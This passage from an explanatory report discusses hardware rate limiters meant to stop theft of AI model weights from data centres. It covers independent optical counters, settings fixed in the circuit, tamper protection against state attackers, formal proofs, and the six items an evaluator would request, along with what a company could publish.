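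Design tools and manufacture are harder to check because a hidden change may have no effect until an attacker activates it. Redwood Research suggests using optical splitters to send copies of the outgoing signal to several independent counters, some made by entirely different processes. These counters could have no network connection and just show the total on a screen. An attacker would have to corrupt all of them to hide a large transfer. The counters only raise an alarm, so the company still needs a second device in series to stop the data.

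The settings need as much attention as the circuit. If an administrator can raise r from 10 gigabytes to 1 terabyte a day with a command, a thief with that person's password can do the same. The theorem would still hold, but for the higher rate. The designer can fix both numbers in the circuit so that two people must visit the device to change them. The FPGA must also reject any new configuration from the enclave.

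Protection against a state with physical access to the device is the least mature of these safeguards. According to Gekker and colleagues, existing tamper-resistance standards were not written with such attackers in mind, and leading firms estimate that adequate protection will take 18 months to four years to develop. Those estimates are for hardware that stores the weights. A limiter is easier to protect because it has no weights to hide and only needs to cut the link when someone opens it. But an attacker inside the building could bypass the limiter with a cable, so the wiring on both sides needs the same protection.

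### What an evaluator would need

An evaluator should ask the company for six things:

1. the theorem, with the values of b and r and an exact definition of which bytes count;
2. the hardware code, the proof and instructions for running the proof again;
3. evidence that the circuit on the installed chip matches the verified code;
4. a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each;
5. results of tests on the finished device;
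6. plans of all cables, inspection records, and the names of everyone who can change the settings.

Hickey's method makes the first two items easier to judge in two ways. He asks his agents for a simpler restatement of each theorem and a proof that the original theorem implies it. A reader who checks only the simpler version may miss part of what the agents proved, but will not believe more than they proved. He also asks for tests that are supposed to fail. For example, an evaluator could replace the limiter's 64-bit counter with a 32-bit one and rerun the proof. If it still succeeded, the theorem would be too weak or the tool faulty.

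To test the proof's assumptions, a tester could send data at full speed for three days, cut the power at random moments, overheat the device and flood it with empty packets. An independent counter on the outgoing link should never record more than 40 gigabytes, the value of b + r·t in the example. The SL5 draft already calls for regular attempts to smuggle data out. But Gekker and colleagues warn that no commercial testing service can fully imitate a well-funded state, so passing such a test is only limited evidence.

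The company could publish most of the first five items. Knowing the cap would help an attacker little, since anyone who controls the enclave can measure it. Lee and colleagues make everything about IOValve's configuration public except its encryption keys. Vigor's developers have published their policer's code with commands for repeating its verification, and Hickey has done the same for his proofs. The cable plans, the details of the tamper sensors and the names of key holders should stay secret.

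Publication would be especially valuable because the SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief approve its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Outsiders could check the theorem and the proof, but not which circuit is on the chip in the data centre. The company would have to let an independent inspector check that by reading the stored circuit, comparing its digital fingerprint with the published one, and following the cable from the limiter to the wall.
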